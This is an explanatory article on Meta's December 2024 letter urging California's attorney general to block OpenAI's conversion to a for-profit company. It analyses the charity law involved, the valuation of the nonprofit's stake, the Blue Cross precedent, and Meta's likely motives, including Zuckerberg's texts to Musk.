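# Meta's December 2024 letter urging California's attorney general to block OpenAI's conversion

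## What did Meta ask the attorney general to do?

On 12 December 2024, Meta Platforms, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. OpenAI, a competitor of Meta and the maker of ChatGPT, was founded as a charity in 2015 and planned to move its business out of the charity's control. Meta told Bonta that other startups would copy the plan, raising tax-advantaged donations first and taking profits later. The Wall Street Journal reported the letter the next day.

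Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) as a Delaware corporation without shareholders, and ran it from California. In November 2016 the Internal Revenue Service granted it 501(c)(3) status, under which a charity pays no federal income tax and its donors can deduct their gifts. The founders expected gifts to pay for the research. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* puts cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk, in addition to computing credits from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

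It was nowhere near enough. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a later letter to Bonta, the company's lawyers wrote that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. So in 2019 the board created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, with capped profits. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a ceiling, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. Not for Private Gain (2025), a coalition of law professors, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, described the other safeguards in an open letter. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the mission came before their returns, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary.

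By 2024 investors wanted OpenAI to have a simpler structure. In September, CalMatters recounts, Reuters reported that OpenAI would move control of its core business from the nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The following month OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round on terms that let investors reclaim their money if the conversion did not happen within two years. Not for Private Gain quotes OpenAI telling a judge that investors had insisted on redemption with interest if it failed to "simplify its capital structure". OpenAI was therefore working to a deadline when Meta wrote, and any long delay would have been expensive.

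### Why a state attorney general has a say

A charity's property consists of charitable assets, which it must use for its stated purpose and may not give away to private persons. Unlike an ordinary company, a charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors, and the people it exists to benefit (in OpenAI's case, all of humanity) are too many and too scattered to police it. In the United States, the job of enforcing the rule falls mainly to the states.

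The California Legislature's *Government Code section 12598* gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting the assets of charities. Under the Legislature's *California § 12588*, he may investigate their transactions and relationships. He may also go to court, and under the Legislature's *Government Code section 12591*, no court may modify or end a charitable trust unless he is a party to the case. In a brief to the state's supreme court, the California Attorney General (2022) counted well over 100,000 organizations under his supervision, so a good deal of that supervision must depend on someone pointing out a problem.

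The attorney general is not the only one who can sue over a breach of a charitable trust. Under the California Legislature's *Corporations Code section 5142*, the charity, its officers and its directors may also sue, as may anyone with a contractual, property or reversionary interest in the assets (a reversionary interest is a right to get them back). Directors can also sue fellow directors for self-dealing, as Guerrero (2023) explained for the California Supreme Court in *Turner v. Victoria*. Other private people may sue if the attorney general grants them relator status, which is permission to bring a case on the public's behalf.

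That list leaves out donors, the general public and competitors. Meta, as a competitor, therefore had no obvious charity-law suit of its own and had good reason to write a letter instead. Donors may still be able to sue. In the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted for that stage of the case that Musk could sue as a settlor, meaning someone whose gift creates a trust. She cited a modern trend in trust law, but considered it a toss-up whether his gifts had created a trust at all.

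OpenAI had ties to two states, each with its own attorney general. According to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the nonprofit registered with California's registry of charities, which includes out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there. But OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Attorney General's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) says that Attorney General Kathy Jennings had begun her own review more than a year before late October 2025, and so at least some weeks before Meta's letter. Business Standard reported that she told the federal court about the review at the end of December 2024.

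Meta wrote only to California's attorney general, although the charity answered to two states. The extent of California's authority was partly in dispute. Courts generally apply the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal management. A coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 argued that the doctrine did not apply to OpenAI. OpenAI declined to argue the point, writing that there was little benefit in doing so while it was cooperating with both states' attorneys general. Gonzalez Rogers applied the California sections to Musk's claims.

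### The case Meta made, and its two quotations

Meta complained that OpenAI had used its nonprofit mission to raise billions of dollars and now wanted to change its status while keeping everything it had gained. Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s for-profit conversion too* quotes Meta calling this "wrong" and accusing OpenAI of "taking and reappropriating assets it built as a charity". In its description of the fundraising, Meta conflated donations with investment. The nonprofit itself received a little over a hundred million dollars in cash donations, while the billions came from investors who put money into the capped-profit subsidiary and expected a return.

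To show that OpenAI's assets could not be used for private benefit, Meta quoted the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. The quotation is accurate, with several ellipses. Under the quoted text, the corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person", its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and no part of its income or assets may ever benefit a private person. One ellipsis omits a sentence in which OpenAI promised that its technology would benefit the public and that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Another omits all of Article Fourth, which restricts lobbying, bans campaigning for candidates and forbids any activity not permitted to a tax-exempt charity. The last omits only a cross-reference, "in Article THREE hereof".

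None of these cuts makes Meta's argument look stronger than it is. The open-source sentence would have helped Meta, and Gonzalez Rogers quoted it three months later when she explained why the public might benefit from an injunction. Meta also stopped quoting just before the dissolution clause, which requires any assets left when the corporation winds up to go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for a public purpose, so investors could not receive them. That clause was less relevant to OpenAI's plan because OpenAI did not propose to dissolve anything. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, responded to Meta's letter by saying that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would receive "full value for its current stake" in the business, as Jaiswal reported for Reuters in *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit*.

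A more serious weakness is that Meta quoted the 2015 wording, which OpenAI amended in April 2020. Not for Private Gain quotes the amended purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (OpenAI uses "artificial general intelligence" for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) Both versions rule out private gain, but the 2015 purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and a rich foundation with a block of shares could plausibly go on doing that. Under the 2020 purpose, an opponent can argue that the charity needs control of OpenAI's technology and that no price makes up for losing it. The coalition made this argument in April 2025, but Meta did not.

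Meta also quoted OpenAI's website, where the company said it "initially believed" a 501(c)(3) organization would be the best vehicle for developing AI safely and without the pull of profit. That statement led into OpenAI's account of why it changed course in 2019. OpenAI wrote elsewhere that a nonprofit structure had "seemed fitting" until the need for computing power became clear. The passage is therefore good evidence of what the founders thought in 2015, but poor evidence that they promised to keep every part of OpenAI a charity. Meta's argument didn't need such a promise, because the certificate was enough to show that the charity had irrevocably dedicated its property, and founders don't release that property by changing their minds.

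### The four requests

In its headline, Engadget said Meta was trying to "stop" the conversion, and Jaiswal wrote that Meta was urging Bonta to "block" it. Those verbs fairly convey Meta's attitude but only loosely describe its requests. Meta asked for a review, which might have ended with the conversion going ahead on better terms, and for a pause that would have extended well beyond the conversion.

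Meta wanted the review to cover the transaction and any related transfer of assets. Its letter did not prompt the inquiry by Bonta's office, which had already begun. On 6 December, six days before Meta wrote, deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI asking about its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and how it intended to transfer them out of the nonprofit. He wanted an answer by 8 January. He relied on the same principle as Meta, that OpenAI's assets "are irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". CalMatters reported the inquiry in January 2025, and when it asked whether OpenAI had replied, a spokesperson declined to comment on "an ongoing investigation". Meta may well have known that the question was open, because Bloomberg had reported in November that OpenAI was in talks with the office.

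Meta also wanted Bonta to establish whether past transfers had already depleted the nonprofit. The obvious candidate was the 2019 transfer of some of the nonprofit's assets to its capped-profit subsidiary. The law requires a charity to receive fair value when its assets pass to a for-profit business. OpenAI answered this charge in May 2025, when the nonprofits' petition raised it again. Its lawyers wrote that the nonprofit had received a capped equity stake in the subsidiary and kept its claim on all profits above the caps. They said an independent valuation commissioned by the board had found that the stake was worth the fair market value of the assets.

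If that is right, the nonprofit swapped one asset for another and lost nothing. But the lawyers didn't give a figure for the valuation or name the valuer. Outsiders can do little to check such an assurance, while an attorney general has the power to investigate a charity's transactions. This request was therefore perhaps the most useful one Meta made, though it didn't make the headlines.

Meta's most drastic request was that Bonta make OpenAI pause all for-profit activity. OpenAI had run its commercial business through the capped-profit subsidiary since 2019, so, taken literally, the request covered ChatGPT subscriptions and sales to business customers as well as new investment. The pause would have come while the investors' two-year deadline was approaching. The request also challenged a structure that OpenAI had announced publicly in 2019 and said it had reported to the attorney general's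 office in 2020.

Bonta would have had trouble getting such an order from a court. In a suit under section 5142, California judges may halt the performance of a contract only if every party to the contract is before the court, nobody has given value under it in good faith without actual notice of the trust restriction, and a halt is equitable. OpenAI's investors might struggle to claim they had no notice, because the company had warned them in writing that its duty to the mission took precedence over profit. But OpenAI also had a great many customers, and those that had simply bought access to a language model had probably received no such warning.

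Lastly, Meta urged Bonta to take direct action and said it regarded Musk and Shivon Zilis as fit to represent the interests of Californians. Zilis, a former OpenAI employee, was Musk's co-plaintiff. They had tried to bring Bonta into their lawsuit on their side, and had named him as a defendant when he did not respond. Musk was a member of the nonprofit until February 2018 and Zilis from March 2019 to March 2023, and the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017 made its directors its members. Either could have sued without anyone's permission while in office. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that they could not bring the self-dealing claim as former members. The surest way for them to regain the ability to bring it was to get relator status from Bonta.

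The two parts of this last request fit together awkwardly. A relator is most useful when the attorney general does not bring the case himself, so direct action by Bonta would reduce the need for Musk. Musk's fitness for the role was also in question, because a relator is supposed to stand in for the public and he had founded a rival AI company, xAI, in March 2023. Bonta's office refused the pair relator status in April 2025, and OpenAI informed the court a day later in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) lists among the reasons that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use.

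## Would the conversion have set the precedent Meta described?

The conversion probably would not have set the precedent Meta described, because the donors in Meta's account would not have received the profits. CalMatters quoted Meta's warning of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley". In Meta's account, donors would give money to a new charity and deduct their gifts, and the charity would spend the money on early research. Once the technology sold, the charity would become a for-profit company, and the early backers would share the profits like other investors, but with a tax break as well. Rival startups would then copy the method because they couldn't otherwise compete.

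Meta was right that OpenAI had raised tax-deductible gifts and spent them on research, and that by late 2024 it wanted to move a very successful business out of the charity's control. But Meta was wrong to suggest that the conversion would give early donors an investor's return. People who give money to a charity don't own any part of it, so they have no shares that could gain value in a conversion.

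### A donor and a shareholder

Suppose a donor gives $10 million in cash to a new AI charity. At a tax rate of 37%, the deduction saves her $3.7 million. An investor buys $10 million of shares in an ordinary AI startup and gets no deduction. If both ventures fail, the donor is better off, because she has her $3.7 million and the investor has only whatever tax relief he can claim on the loss. If both ventures grow a hundredfold, the investor has shares worth $1 billion and the donor still has $3.7 million.

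The shareholder comes out ahead if his shares end up worth more than $3.7 million, or 37 cents per dollar invested. Anyone who wants to make money from a startup and thinks it has a reasonable chance is therefore better off buying shares.

The donor's gift buys her no shares, but the charity can own some. Suppose it puts its research into a subsidiary and, after outside investors buy in, holds 30% of a business worth $1 billion. Its stake, worth $300 million, is a charitable asset. If the business then sells $250 million of new shares at a fair price, the charity's holding falls to 24%, but 24% of a $1.25 billion business is still $300 million. Investors who want to buy the charity out have to pay it that $300 million, and none of the money goes to the donor.

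The invented donor can be compared with a real one, Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million and received no shares. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) quotes him telling the jury that he had provided "essentially free funding" for what became an $800 billion company. His lawyers hired an economist, C. Paul Wazzan, to convert the gifts into a share of OpenAI's present value. *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk; An xAI Hiring Spree* (Drew) reported that Wazzan's estimate was up to $109 billion and that Judge Gonzalez Rogers was sceptical. By the trial the figure was $134 billion, according to the Daily Journal.

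If gifts turned into equity in the way Meta feared, Musk's donations would have given him a stake in OpenAI, and he would have needed neither the economist nor the lawsuit. Meta's endorsement of him as a representative of Californians therefore fit poorly with its tax argument. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that his lawyers accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, rather than donors, of enriching themselves.

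### How much came from donors

Donors also provided very little of OpenAI's money. On top of the $137 million in cash, OpenAI (2024) counts $1.8 million in computing credits and discounts from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, for a total of about $240 million. In 2019, the capped-profit subsidiary raised over $100 million in a first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft. Microsoft's investment had reached $13 billion by 2023, and the October 2024 round added $6.6 billion. By the time Meta wrote, investors had put in close to $20 billion, about 80 times as much as the donors.

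Nobody could claim a charitable deduction on the investors' money, so the tax subsidy was much smaller than Meta's reference to billions suggested. If individuals taxed at 37% had given all the donated cash, their deductions would have cost the US Treasury about $51 million over several years. The nonprofit's exemption from income tax was probably worth little in that period, because by OpenAI's account it had "no products, no business, and no commercial revenue".

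A promising AI startup can raise $51 million from venture capitalists without much trouble and without seeking donations, which weakens Meta's claim that rivals would have to copy the method. OpenAI estimated in 2019 that it would need around $10 billion, and it gave up on raising that much from donors.

### How insiders could profit

Meta would have had a better argument if it had written about founders and early investors. A gift is attractive to a founder because the donor takes no shares in return. The charity is supposed to hold a stake in the donor's place, but if it accepts too little for that stake, the other owners keep the difference.

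In the invented example, suppose the charity gives up its $300 million stake for shares worth only $100 million. The other owners gain $200 million between them. If the woman who gave $10 million had later bought 10% of the business, her part of that gain would be about $29 million, more than four times what the gift cost her after tax. So the scheme Meta described can work, but only for a donor who is also an investor, and only if the charity is badly underpaid.

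Some of OpenAI's early supporters later became investors. CalMatters names LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the backers of the 2015 nonprofit, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI’s problems* (Hetzner, 2024) lists him among the major investors in the business. Microsoft first supplied cheap computing and later billions of dollars. These cases show that the donors and investors Meta described can be the same, but neither is evidence that the supporter was planning to invest when it helped the charity, or that the charity got a bad deal.

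Founders can get a stake without donating. Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 that he received his when OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. He also testified that his financial interests still came second to the mission. His stake is worth $30 billion, according to AM 920 The Answer's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*. Brockman has worked at OpenAI since the beginning, and any startup would have paid a founder in shares. The question for the charity is whether insiders got those shares too cheaply.

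Whether the conversion would have set that precedent depends partly on the 2019 transfer. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the nonprofit handed over intellectual property and employees in exchange for an equity stake. OpenAI defended that stake as fair value in its May 2025 letter to Bonta. Even a scrupulous appraiser might have put a low value on what the nonprofit transferred, because OpenAI had no product to sell until 2020.

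A low price in 2019 need not have harmed the charity much, because the charity also kept the right to all profits above the investors' caps. If the business turned out to be worth far more than expected, most of the unexpected gain would go to the charity. The 2019 price therefore matters less than the price of removing the caps. An investor who knew in 2019 that the caps would eventually come off would have been getting a much better deal than the documents showed.

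Not For Private Gain quotes Altman explaining in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Researchers who believed him may have joined OpenAI for that reason. Former employees told the court in Musk's case that the nonprofit's control of the business had been "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent", and OpenAI's lawyers quoted them approvingly in the letter to Bonta. A conventional company that took over those researchers would also be keeping talent that the charity's promises had helped to attract. The value of that reputation is hard to estimate, and a valuation of patents and code could easily miss it.

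### What was the charity's stake worth?

Bret Taylor's promise of "full value" for the nonprofit's stake would remove most of the danger if kept. Taylor had made the same statement to Hetzner about three weeks before Meta's letter, so it was not a response to Meta's tax argument. He also did not specify what the stake included. The nonprofit had both a claim on future profits and control of the company.

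Outsiders produced wildly different figures for the nonprofit's interests, at a time when investors valued the whole business at $157 billion:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $21 million | The nonprofit's net assets on its tax return for 2023, reported by Hetzner |
| Over $30 billion | A 20% premium for giving up control, proposed by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen |
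| About $37.5 billion | The stake that OpenAI reportedly planned to give the nonprofit |
| At most $78.5 billion | Half of the business, based on a reading of OpenAI's tax filing by Rose Chan Loui of UCLA's law school |

The last two figures come from Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, which put the range of expert opinion at $1 billion to $100 billion. The $21 million is an accounting figure and is almost useless for estimating market value. Weissman's premium is for control alone, so if he is right, the buyers would owe it in addition to the value of the nonprofit's claim on profits. Chan Loui's ceiling leaves out control. She inferred it from OpenAI's declaration that it had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them, which probably meant that the nonprofit was entitled to no more than half of future profits.

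Lawyers disagreed about whether the charity had to be paid separately for giving up control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, told Transformer that the law did not require it. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, also of UCLA, thought the charity was owed compensation for everything of value it lost, including control and the dedication of the business to charitable purposes. They seem to be right, because a charity that gives up something valuable for nothing has not received fair value, whatever the parties call it.

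Investors' behaviour suggests that control was valuable. They had reserved the right to take their money back, with 9% interest according to Transformer, if OpenAI kept its structure. Michael Labriola, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, said that removing the charity's control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors. If so, buyers could afford to pay the charity for giving up control.

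Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, was less worried about the price. He expected OpenAI and Microsoft to err on the side of paying more because an investigation would take time they couldn't spare, and he told Hetzner that OpenAI had praised its technology too loudly to "lowball the price". His first argument is good, but the second is weaker because boasting raises the value of the whole company without establishing how much of it the charity owns. The charity also couldn't count on a hard negotiation. Chan Loui observed that the directors most inclined to protect the nonprofit had left, and that those remaining were friendly to Altman.

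The argument over price continued after OpenAI dropped its original plan. In September 2025, OpenAI proposed giving the nonprofit a $100 billion stake while leaving it in control. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* suggested instead that the minimum payment to the charity for removing the caps should be the difference between what the business is worth without them and what it would be worth with them. Investors at the time valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, up from $86 billion less than two years earlier, and Public Citizen thought the difference might well exceed $100 billion. The method is sensible in principle, but nobody can observe what a capped OpenAI would have sold for in 2025, and much of the increase in value came from new products and customers.

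The nonprofit eventually received about 26% of the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests and had therefore lost a fortune. That is hard to reconcile with Chan Loui's reading of the tax filing unless OpenAI becomes profitable enough for investors to reach their caps, in which case the charity's old share would have kept growing. How much the charity gave up therefore depends on how profitable one expects OpenAI to become. On paper, the charity has done well so far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025. Even if the charity should have received more, the company came nowhere near taking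 its assets for free.

### Blue Cross of California

OpenAI would not have been the first charity to set such a precedent. In the 1990s Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary. CalMatters reports that it later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. One foundation was the California Endowment, whose former chief executive, Robert Ross, joined a commission that OpenAI set up in 2025 to advise its nonprofit.

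Blue Cross had already gone through the same basic sequence as OpenAI, with a charity first, then a for-profit subsidiary and finally a large payment of stock. Musk's lawyers, quoted by The Next Web, asserted that no corporation had ever gone from tax-exempt charity to "a $157 billion for-profit, market-paralyzing gorgon". They may be right about the size, but the sequence wasn't new. Hetzner traces the hybrid structure to a 1998 Internal Revenue Service decision that let nonprofit clinics team up with for-profit companies as long as the nonprofit kept final control.

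In the letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers rejected the comparison with health-care conversions, mainly because the nonprofit would now stay in control and was not being converted. That was true of the May 2025 plan but not of the plan Meta had attacked. They also pointed out that California's actions in the 1990s relied on statutes about health facilities. That is a fair objection to using the same procedure, but not to applying the general rule that a charity must receive fair value for its property, which OpenAI itself relied on when it defended the 2019 transfer.

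A better reason to distinguish Blue Cross is that money was a reasonable substitute for what the charity gave up. A foundation with billions of dollars can pay for a great deal of health care without running an insurance company, but it is much less clear that it can ensure artificial general intelligence benefits everyone if somebody else controls the company building it. For that reason, Not For Private Gain opposed selling control at any price. Weissman drew a more practical lesson from Blue Cross and wanted any payment to go to a nonprofit entirely separate from OpenAI, so that the company could not influence how the nonprofit spent it.

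### Have other startups copied OpenAI?

There is little sign that the conversion set this precedent. No startup appears to have raised deductible gifts since 2025 with the evident aim of becoming for-profit once its technology sold. Musk, who knew OpenAI's structure well, did not copy it when he founded xAI in 2023. According to OpenAI's lawyers, xAI was a Nevada public benefit corporation without a charitable mission, and it had raised more than $12 billion by May 2025.

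This is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI took almost ten years to go from founding to recapitalization, so a founder who began copying it in late 2025 would have made little visible progress by now. But OpenAI announced its capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, so anyone who wanted to start a research charity with a business attached has had seven years to do it.

In March 2024, nine months before Meta's letter, Altman said he would "heavily discourage" any startup from beginning as a nonprofit and adding a for-profit arm later. "I don't think we'll set a precedent here", he said in remarks quoted by Hetzner. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI's experience supports his view. Its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of the structure. Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax scholar at Yeshiva University, agreed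 with Altman, but because he thought there were few ways to convert a charity without incurring a big tax bill and a lawsuit from a state or the federal government.

Gómez's reasoning depends on governments enforcing the rules, and Horwitz was not sure they would. "When you're talking about numbers like $150 billion," she told Transformer, "the law has a way of getting weak." The courts have also given would-be imitators little guidance, since the jury in Musk's case never reached the question of whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. If founders came to believe they could buy out a charity cheaply, the method would become much more tempting, but they would still have to find donors willing to fund the research and get nothing back.

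## Why did Meta send the letter?

Meta most likely sent the letter to slow a competitor. It probably also wanted to please Elon Musk, which would explain why a letter about charity law vouched for him. Meta told Bonta it objected because the conversion broke charity law and gave OpenAI an unfair advantage, and its executives may well have believed that.

### The reason Meta gave

A competitor can complain in good faith that startups might copy OpenAI. Companies that pay tax and sell shares to raise money have reason to object when a rival gets a subsidy, and they are often the first to notice it. Meta's main legal point was also conventional, and Bonta's deputy had raised it with OpenAI six days earlier.

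Still, the subsidy was too small to worry Meta much. The deductions on OpenAI's cash gifts cost the US Treasury perhaps $51 million. *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports Altman's claim that Meta later offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million each, nearly twice the tax break. Meta may have been thinking of future startups rather than OpenAI, but its warning about them depended on donors sharing in the profits, which Meta's lawyers can hardly have expected.

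### A competitor with a deadline

A long investigation would have hurt OpenAI even if it ended in approval, because of the investors' two-year deadline. Meta had its own family of language models, Llama, and stood to gain from any delay. In a 2025 court filing, OpenAI called Meta and Musk two of its most significant competitors, according to Meenaktshi and Kalia.

The best evidence for this motive is Meta's request that OpenAI pause all for-profit activity. Bonta could have protected the charity by stopping assets from leaving it. Stopping OpenAI's sales as well would have damaged the charity, because its main asset was its interest in the business making those sales. Someone who cared mainly about the nonprofit would ask for this only if they thought commercial activity was harming the mission, an odd view for Meta to take. But lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, so perhaps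 nobody at Meta gave the request much thought.

OpenAI's later complaints about Meta are weaker evidence. *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a filing that describes Meta as "spending heavily" on AI and trying to poach OpenAI's employees with packages of $100 million or more. But the hiring campaign came after the letter, so it is better evidence of how badly Meta wanted to catch up in 2025 than of what it intended in December 2024.

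A week after the letter, Altman gave an interview to Bari Weiss's publication, The Free Press. *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is ‘Clearly a Bully’* (Carter, 2024) reports that Altman attributed much of Musk's animosity to OpenAI's recent success and to Musk's running a direct competitor. The same explanation fits Meta at least as well, because Musk, as a founder and donor, could also claim that OpenAI had betrayed him personally, while Meta had no such history with the charity.

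Meta may not have expected much from the letter, especially if it knew that Bonta's office was already looking into the conversion. But even a small chance of delaying a major competitor would have justified the little time its lawyers needed to write a letter.

### Zuckerberg's texts to Musk

By December 2024, Musk was one of President-elect Donald Trump's closest advisers, and a company that wanted a good relationship with the new administration had reason to want one with him. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was starting from a low base. A SpaceX rocket had exploded in 2016 with a satellite for Meta's internet project on board, and in 2023 Musk had offered to fight him in a cage. Meta also gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. (Rogelberg's 2026 article dates the gift to 2020, which must be a slip, since the inauguration was in January 2025.)

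Internal Tech Emails' *Mark Zuckerberg texts Elon Musk* (2026) has transcripts of two exchanges between the men, both from the record of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The first was on 13 December 2024, the day after Meta wrote to Bonta. Zuckerberg told Musk that Meta had sent California's attorney general a letter "supporting your lawsuit against OpenAI". He wrote that someone had leaked it and it would be public within the hour, and added, "Wanted to make sure you heard this from me." Musk replied "Ok". Zuckerberg then suggested a call in the next few days to discuss an idea.

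Zuckerberg knew about the letter and was happy for Musk to think of it as help. Meta had openly told Bonta that Musk and Zilis were fit to represent Californians, so he was not revealing a secret purpose. The text also doesn't establish that he sent the letter to help Musk, because he may have had his own reasons and described it in the way Musk would like best.

Zuckerberg's text to Musk counts against the theory that Meta and Musk wrote the letter together. He presented the letter as news after Meta had sent it, which he would hardly have needed to do if Musk had helped draft it. Meta's lawyers could still have spoken to Musk's lawyers beforehand. The timing is also slight evidence against the idea that Meta meant the letter mainly as a favour to Musk, because Zuckerberg told him about it only when the press was about to report it, though the delay was only one day.

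Zuckerberg wrote to Musk that "Someone (not us)" had leaked the letter, but some press accounts have garbled this. SFist, a San Francisco news site, reported that he had told Musk that someone at Meta leaked it. The difference matters because a deliberate leak would suggest that Meta wanted to frighten OpenAI's investors as well as inform Bonta. The denial rests only on Zuckerberg's word, but he had no obvious reason to lie in a private message to a man who would probably have welcomed the publicity.

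The second exchange took place on 3 February 2025, when Musk was running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's programme for cutting federal staff and contracts. Zuckerberg wrote that DOGE seemed to be making progress. He said Meta's teams were ready to take down posts that threatened Musk's staff or exposed their private details, and he asked whether he could do anything else. Musk responded with a heart and asked whether Zuckerberg was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP [intellectual property] with me and some others". Zuckerberg offered to discuss it "live", and Musk said he would call in the morning.

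SFist called Zuckerberg's texts "kiss-assy", and the description fits this one, in which he offered his company's help to a man with a great deal of power over the federal government. But he sent it more than seven weeks after the letter and about a different subject, so it is better evidence of the two men's relationship than of Meta's reasons for sending the letter.

The letter's endorsement of Musk is more direct evidence that Meta wanted to please him. Meta could have made its whole charity-law argument without mentioning him, and it was already asking Bonta to act himself. But helping Musk's lawsuit was also a way to slow OpenAI down. Without Meta's internal documents, nobody can tell how much each motive counted.

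Zuckerberg's December "idea" seems unlikely to have been a joint bid for OpenAI. Musk was the one who brought up the bid in February, and he asked as if the subject were new.

### The bid Meta did not join

A week after the February exchange, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's operating assets. OpenAI's lawyers made the four-page offer public two days later, according to *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI* (Mathews, 2025). OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer, and the company called it a "sham bid" meant to hinder its fundraising. Quartz quoted Altman as telling Axios, "OpenAI is not for sale."

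Even a failed bid could make the conversion harder. OpenAI was reportedly planning to give the nonprofit a stake worth about $37.5 billion. The $97.4 billion offer, although not for exactly the same thing, gave critics a much higher figure to cite when arguing about fair value. By OpenAI's own account, neither Meta nor Zuckerberg signed the letter of intent, though Meta might have joined the bid if it had wanted to obstruct OpenAI by every available means. Meta was evidently willing to cooperate with Musk only up to a point, or perhaps unwilling to pay what joining would have required.

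The bid also made Meta's endorsement of Musk look worse. Less than eight weeks after Meta told Bonta that Musk could represent the public, Musk was asking Meta's chief executive to help him buy the charity's assets. The offer was not improper in itself, because a charity may sell its assets for fair value. But as a buyer Musk would want a low price, when anyone representing the charity's beneficiaries should want a high one.

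### The fight over Meta's documents

OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025, partly over the bid, and on 18 June it subpoenaed Meta for documents. Meta objected on 2 July. According to Quartz, the two companies conferred four times without settling the dispute, and in August OpenAI asked the court to order Meta to comply.

OpenAI wanted Meta's communications about the bid, including any with Musk. It also wanted documents "concerning any actual or potential restructuring or recapitalization of OpenAI", as quoted by Meenaktshi and Kalia. Read literally, the second request would have covered drafts of the December letter and whatever Meta's staff wrote to each other about why they should send it. No other known request in the case came as close to addressing Meta's motives.

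Meta told the court that OpenAI should get what it needed from Musk, and that Meta's own communications about OpenAI's restructuring were irrelevant. It also argued, in a passage that Rogelberg quoted in 2025, that its documents "can hold no evidence of 'coordination' with Musk", because Meta did not join the bid. This denial covered only the bid, not the letter to Bonta. The argument is also weak, because two companies can discuss a bid, or quietly help each other with one, without both signing it. When Meta made the argument, the public did not know that Zuckerberg had offered to discuss the idea with Musk. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid*, wrote only that it was unclear whether any evidence of coordination existed.

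Musk's lawyers also opposed OpenAI's request. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's lawyers try to block OpenAI's bid to obtain Meta documents* (2025) reports OpenAI's answer that many of the communications about the bid had been oral. The texts are consistent with this, since in both exchanges the two men went on to arrange a call. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that at the end of August a magistrate judge postponed discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) about the bid and any part Meta played in it. OpenAI therefore did not get Meta's internal discussions of the letter, at least for the time being.

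### OpenAI's letter to the attorneys general

The texts became public in March 2026. On 6 April, three weeks before jury selection in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Bonta, who had received Meta's letter, and to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that he asked them to investigate possible "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk. Russell's *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* reports that Kwon also accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding while Musk looked for damaging information about Altman. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described a coordinated effort by two of the richest and most powerful people in the world.

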